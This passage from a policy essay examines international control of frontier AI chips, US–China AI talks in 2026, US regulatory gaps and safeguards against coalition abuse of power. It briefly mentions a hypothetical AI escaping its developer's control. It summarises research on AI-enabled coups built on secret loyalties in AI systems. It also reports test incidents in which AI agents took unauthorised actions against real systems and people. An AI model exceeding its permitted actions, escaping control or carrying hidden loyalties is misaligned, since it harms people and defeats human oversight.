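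The drafters admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. Chatham House thinks that lasting international rules may emerge only in a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse politically than cooperating. An agreement drafted in advance could then save time, but only if people survived the crisis and both governments interpreted it in much the same way.

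### An international monopoly

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US State Department in 1946, concluded that inspectors could not make the world safe while countries ran their own atomic industries, because inspectors would have to distinguish peaceful work from preparations for a bomb, and governments would argue endlessly about the difference. It proposed instead that an international authority should itself control uranium and thorium, including the mines.

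Applied to AI, this would mean one international body trained all frontier systems and controlled the chips needed to train them. Inspectors would no longer have to judge whether a national training run was safe, because any large run outside the body would be a violation. Scher and his colleagues would leave data centres with their present owners and monitor what those owners did. A monopoly could therefore require less intrusive monitoring, but it would take far more away from national governments and companies.

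Emery‑Xu and colleagues see two further advantages to a joint AI project. If it could pull far enough ahead, others might give up competing. Members could also place its data centres where any great power could destroy them, which would give each member a crude way to shut it down if another seized control. But a breakaway group with a better algorithm might still need only a few chips, and members would have to trust that the most influential state wouldn't use the joint body for its own ends.

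The nuclear plan failed. The version the United States took to the United Nations in June 1946 would have let the country keep its bombs until the new system was working, and would have removed the great powers' veto over punishments. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the American weapons destroyed first. A monopoly on AI would raise the same question of who must act first, because the United States would have to hand over its lead before it could be certain that China had nothing hidden.

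### What did Trump and Xi agree in 2026?

Actual talks have been much more modest. After President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes nearly identical wording from both sides and says the next exchange is due by or in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

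The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump nevertheless said they had agreed to work out joint safety measures, RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reported the next day.

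The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific. He said the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations and that a human should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in a television interview and cited no written text. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the commitment.

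Bessent's description does not specify what counts as a major operation, whether a human has to approve each strike or only the campaign, or how either country would check the other's compliance. The reported agreement also covers only how armed forces use AI, so it would not limit training, open a laboratory to inspectors or link chips to safety rules. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the United States had tightened its chip controls only days before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over those controls as unresolved.

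The incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese system escaped its developer's control, a quick warning might keep the United States from mistaking it for an attack. Scher and his colleagues would also begin with confidence-building steps of this kind, though many more would be needed before the two countries had inspectors in each other's data centres.

### Middle powers without either

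Other countries could try to build frontier AI together instead of waiting for the United States and China. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes that they share the cost of training a model and then each run it on their own computers. Pooling saves the most money in training because that is a large one-time cost, while the cost of running a model grows with its use. The essay cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as examples of countries combining resources.

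The proposal would make its members less dependent on the two largest powers but give them little influence over either. The European Union plans five large computing centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip were as fast as two and a half H100s, 500,000 of them would equal 1.25 million H100s, or about 7 per cent of the computing power the United States probably gains from Nvidia in 2026 alone. American companies would probably design most of the European centres' chips. The essay also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but the count includes people who left for Silicon Valley and might not return.

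Middle powers have more influence as customers. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that even a country with weak AI companies can fine a foreign firm that wants to sell there, and Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have accepted the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models. But a company can train a dangerous model in California and not offer it in Europe. Chatham House also finds that other countries have largely not copied the EU's AI rules, and that middle powers are less willing to adopt strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology.

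Their strongest leverage comes from chipmaking, which the OECD essay does not discuss. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together stop the production of new frontier chips, including those for American companies. No other group that excludes the United States and China has comparable power over both. China already cannot buy EUV machines, so threatening to withhold them would achieve nothing. But China still depends on these countries for older lithography machines, repairs and materials.

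Using this power against the United States would be extremely risky. All five countries rely on American military protection, and their chip industries need American design software and equipment. A quarrel with Washington would be most dangerous for Taiwan. The Dutch government's rejection of the MATCH Act shows that a supplier will sometimes resist American demands to restrict its sales, but the Dutch have not tried to impose conditions on American laboratories.

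These suppliers could more realistically use this leverage to bargain inside a coalition with the United States. Washington needs their help to enforce any rules it makes, and in return they could ask that inspectors examine American laboratories as well as foreign ones. Washington could easily punish a supplier that asked alone, or replace it with promises from the others, so the suppliers would have to agree on the demand before Washington negotiated with each of them separately.

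## What are the dangers of leaving this control to a few states?

Other suppliers have a good reason to want inspectors in American laboratories. A coalition that controls chips can restrain developers elsewhere, but outsiders cannot easily restrain the coalition's own developers, who would have most of the world's AI computing power.

### Do the coalition's members regulate themselves?

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a government review of up to 30 days, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration announced an accord with six companies in September, and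 that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

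Congress has not filled the gap. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The three main proposals before Congress in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

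| Proposal | Who would test models | What else it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Set up an evaluation system | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before each advanced model's release | No Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended harm by their models | Most measures start only after 18 months |

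The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because the government's AI testing centre could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The centre could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. But most measures would not begin for 18 months, and at the growth rates given earlier, effective compute at the frontier would rise almost 60-fold in that time.

California already has a binding AI law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need anyone's approval to release a model. The federal government has actively opposed such state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against suspending them in July 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a later draft bill that would override state rules on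 model development for three years.

The US government has nevertheless shown that it can stop an American model without a new law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Two weeks later, the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI announced that only administration-approved customers could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the resulting system "voluntary" in name only.

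American laboratories therefore do face restraint, but it depends on what officials decide in each case. It also applies mainly to releasing models, so a company can still train a dangerous model and use it internally. If another government adopted strict safety laws in return for chips, it could not point to an American law that required the same.

Among the other likely members, those in the European Union have the strictest rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest systems to assess risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Japan's 2025 law has no penalties, and Taiwan's mostly sets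 out principles. None of these countries has a frontier developer, so they would give up little by adopting strict rules. The United States is the only likely member that would give up much by regulating frontier AI, and it has no federal law on the subject.

### Could safety become an excuse?

A government that can withhold chips for safety reasons can also withhold them to win a trade concession or punish a critic. Outsiders will struggle to tell these motives apart if officials keep the evidence secret. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the June order to Anthropic a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Officials also had a real safety concern, because Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Without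 a published standard, nobody outside the government can judge which motive mattered more.

A similar problem has come up in trade law. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets as well as it did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization, whose appeal judges ruled in 1998 that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and rejected countries' applications for approval without a hearing, written reasons or a right of appeal. The United States changed its procedures but kept the ban, and in 2001 it won a second challenge from Malaysia.

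The case suggests some tests for chip controls. The table applies them to the trade limits on CFCs, the American chip sales to China and the order to Anthropic.

| Test | CFC trade limits | Chip sales to China, 2025–26 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a buyer regain access by removing the danger? | Yes, even outside the treaty | No | Unclear |
| Do equally dangerous projects at home face the same limit? | Yes | No | No, the order covered only foreign nationals |
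| Can money or an unrelated concession buy an exemption? | No | Yes, a share of the revenue | No sign of it |
| Did officials publish the standard in advance? | Yes | Only for the January 2026 policy | No |

Failing a test doesn't prove that a government is acting in bad faith. The order to Anthropic may have covered only foreigners because export law gave officials no power over American users. A selfish motive also doesn't make a measure useless. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The tests matter most when used together. If a buyer can get access by paying but not by becoming safer, safety is probably not the main aim.

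### Would other states accept rules they had no part in writing?

Most governments have little AI computing power to bargain with. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with cloud computing suitable for training AI the "Compute North", those with chips better suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with neither "Compute Deserts". In their October 2023 survey, 17 countries and territories offered Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, and another 13 had only the V100, a model from 2017. All other countries had none, including every African country except South Africa, which had a single cloud region with V100s.

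These categories don't simply follow wealth. The survey put Switzerland and Taiwan in the Compute South and classed the United Arab Emirates, which now plans a huge AI campus, as a desert. It also left out private data centres. But a government with no large data centres on its territory can't inspect AI training or threaten to switch it off, so it has little influence over a coalition that controls both chips and models.

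Governments in the global South have stressed other dangers. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, emphasised equal access, climate resilience and inclusive growth. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026) concludes that countries like India worry less about AI becoming too powerful than about a few wealthy nations capturing its benefits. In July 2025, Brazil, India, South Africa and the other BRICS countries called for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance. India still signed the San Francisco Declaration sixteen months later. This suggests that a government may object to exclusive clubs but still join one if it expects to gain access.

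China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' AI development. As the main target of American controls, China has an obvious interest in this position, and its own mineral controls are also coercive. But its objection matters because, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues, no safety regime can be global without China's government and companies.

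The June order gave other governments a new reason to object because it cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose firms help to make the chips. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October whether the American review framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An article in Lawfare argues that such cut-offs show other countries that depending on American AI is risky. It notes that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. However, that rise began long before June, and low prices probably explain much of it.

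Unequal arrangements can last even when many countries resent them. Almost every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the treaty lets only five members keep nuclear weapons. But in 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly because the nuclear powers had done so little to disarm. Resentment might harm a chip coalition sooner, because the coalition needs customs officers and police in countries like Malaysia and Thailand to stop smuggling. Those officers have little reason to work hard at enforcing rules their governments consider unfair.

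### Would excluded states take fewer precautions?

A country that is short of chips may decide that it can't spare any for safety tests. How much this would help depends on how far behind it is. Suppose a country is nine months behind the frontier, roughly the delay implied by an eightfold gap in chips, and spends 20 per cent of its computing power on safety. Cutting that to 5 per cent would give it 19 per cent more computing power for building models (95 per cent of its total instead of 80). With effective compute at the frontier growing 15-fold a year, that increase would make up just over three weeks of the nine-month gap (ln 1.19 / ln 15 = 0.064 years).

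Saving three weeks by cutting testing would hardly help a country that is nine months behind, but it could decide a race between two countries that are almost level. Skipping a three-month review would make a noticeable difference even to a country nine months behind. A large gap in chips therefore weakens the temptation to cut testing, but not the temptation to rush by skipping longer reviews.

The evidence that exclusion has made Chinese AI less safe is weak. The Cairo Review notes that some Chinese models lacked the guardrails against weapons-related misuse that companies such as Anthropic prioritised. A shortage of chips could explain this, but so could weaker rules or different priorities. China also presented a new network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the American controls began, so exclusion did not stop its safety work.

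Exclusion may do more harm by ending contact between researchers. If laboratories in an excluded state can't learn how others test for a dangerous ability, they may miss it in their own models. A coalition could avoid this by sharing safety methods with everyone, even rivals. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, hoping the Soviet Union would adopt them. Sharing safety methods is harder with AI, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful.

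On balance, an effective embargo probably reduces the danger from an excluded state, because a careless developer can do less harm with weak systems than with strong ones. The danger grows if enough chips get through to keep the state close to the frontier but the embargo still ends its contact with everyone else.

### How could control of chips concentrate power?

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. Events and later work have since made it clearer how this could happen. If a coalition keeps frontier chips from other countries, the most capable AI systems will run mainly in American data centres, and the American government can then decide who may use them.

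In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints the story, also reports that a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that decisions about access are moving from open politics into national security, where fewer people can question them.

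In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that advanced AI could help a leader seize power. Leaders have always needed soldiers, police and officials to do this, and have failed when enough of them refused. AI systems that can do their work would remove that check. The leader could replace people who might object with systems that obey only him, or have developers build a secret loyalty to him into systems that the armed forces then adopt. Exclusive access to the best AI would also help him plan a takeover and deny his opponents equally capable systems to detect or resist it.

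The same advantage could be used against other countries. A government with the only frontier systems might gain military superiority, and could threaten to cut off the chips and AI services that other countries' economies depend on. The entente is meant to give democracies this kind of superiority over authoritarian rivals, but it would also give democratic leaders the means to dominate their own citizens and allies. Amodei himself warned in 2026 that democratic governments and AI companies could misuse AI to seize power.

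The United States has so far taken only early steps on this route. Its restrictions responded to a real cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI expected to release its model more widely within weeks and publicly objected to making the process permanent. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that five senators, including Gillibrand, Schiff and Warner, questioned the government after the shutdown. Courts, elections and rival companies would still constrain a would-be dictator, although AI could weaken each of them.

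Power would not spread evenly if governments left chips alone, because five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute. A coalition might limit American power if members such as the Netherlands and Taiwan used their own chokepoints to demand a say in decisions. But they would concentrate power further if they only enforced decisions made in Washington.

### What if nobody controlled chips?

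Without controls, more countries and companies, including those with the weakest precautions, could build frontier systems. These systems can already behave in ways their operators don't intend. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers reported that, during tests, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that the institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs.

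Many people who build AI systems want some way to slow down. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for doing so. Control over chips could be one of those tools, because a company that slows down alone will probably lose ground to its competitors.

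In the earlier invented example, reducing the number of states building frontier AI from ten to two cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from about 18 to 4 per cent. But if the two remaining states became careless because nobody could check them, the benefit would shrink, and it would disappear if each state's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe rose from 2 to 9.6 per cent.

The calculation leaves out the danger of domination. If people considered permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, the coalition would be worth having only if it raised the yearly chance of tyranny by less than about 14 percentage points. Nobody can estimate these chances well, but the example shows why a coalition needs limits on its own power as well as rules for others.

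### Which safeguards would hold?

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect privacy, and use compute controls only where a risk justifies acting before any harm occurs. They also recommend that governments regularly review the list of controlled technologies and attach procedural safeguards to every control. To prevent hypocrisy, a coalition could add a rule that a member may vote to deny chips only after passing a law that holds its own developers to the same standard.

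**Shared decisions.** CoCom let any member veto a sale, so the strictest member could decide for the whole group. Letting any member supply a disputed buyer would give that power to the most lenient. A coalition of six suppliers could avoid both extremes by requiring four to agree before it cuts off a state. Recipients could also take part in decisions, as they do in the Montreal Protocol's fund. Its committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones, and a contested decision needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each group. But the United States can block most chip sales alone through its foreign direct product rule. A coalition vote would restrain it only if Congress limited that power or the other suppliers were willing to retaliate.

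If controls cover only large clusters of advanced AI chips, officials have fewer chances to interfere with hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses. This safeguard will weaken as better algorithms let smaller clusters reach dangerous capabilities and the coalition lowers the size threshold to cover them. The coalition should therefore have to show that a specific new danger justifies each reduction.

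**Published criteria** are the easiest safeguard to adopt, yet the United States had not published its review framework by mid-October. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the June order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Officials could still publish which models the framework covers, what result triggers a restriction and how a developer can get the restriction lifted. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required public notice and comment before a regulator set its rules, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

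A state that loses access should get written reasons and an appeal before people who did not make the decision, including some from outside the coalition. The appeal has to be quick because the country's share of the world's AI compute shrinks while it waits. If the world total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country wrongly cut off loses about 20 per cent of its share in three months and 60 per cent in a year. The judges would need access to secret evidence, and the coalition would have to obey them even when it was sure they were wrong. The United States is unlikely to accept these terms for China, but it might for Malaysia or Brazil.

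**Expiry dates** force governments to justify a restriction again, but a determined president can get around them. When an earlier American export control law expired in 2001, presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until 2018. An expiry date would work better if the suppliers' agreement itself let sales resume automatically unless enough members voted to renew the ban. Promises to supply chips should last longer than the bans, so that buyers don't have to wonder every year whether their supply will continue.

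**Benefits that survive an election** are the hardest to guarantee. Even a treaty may not be enough, since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice without a vote in Congress. Members could pay several years of benefits into a fund in advance, with no single government controlling it, and place some of the promised computing capacity in neutral countries. A new president could stop future contributions but couldn't take back what the fund already held. The fund could pay in instalments, each after an inspection, to keep a recipient from taking the money and then breaking the rules.
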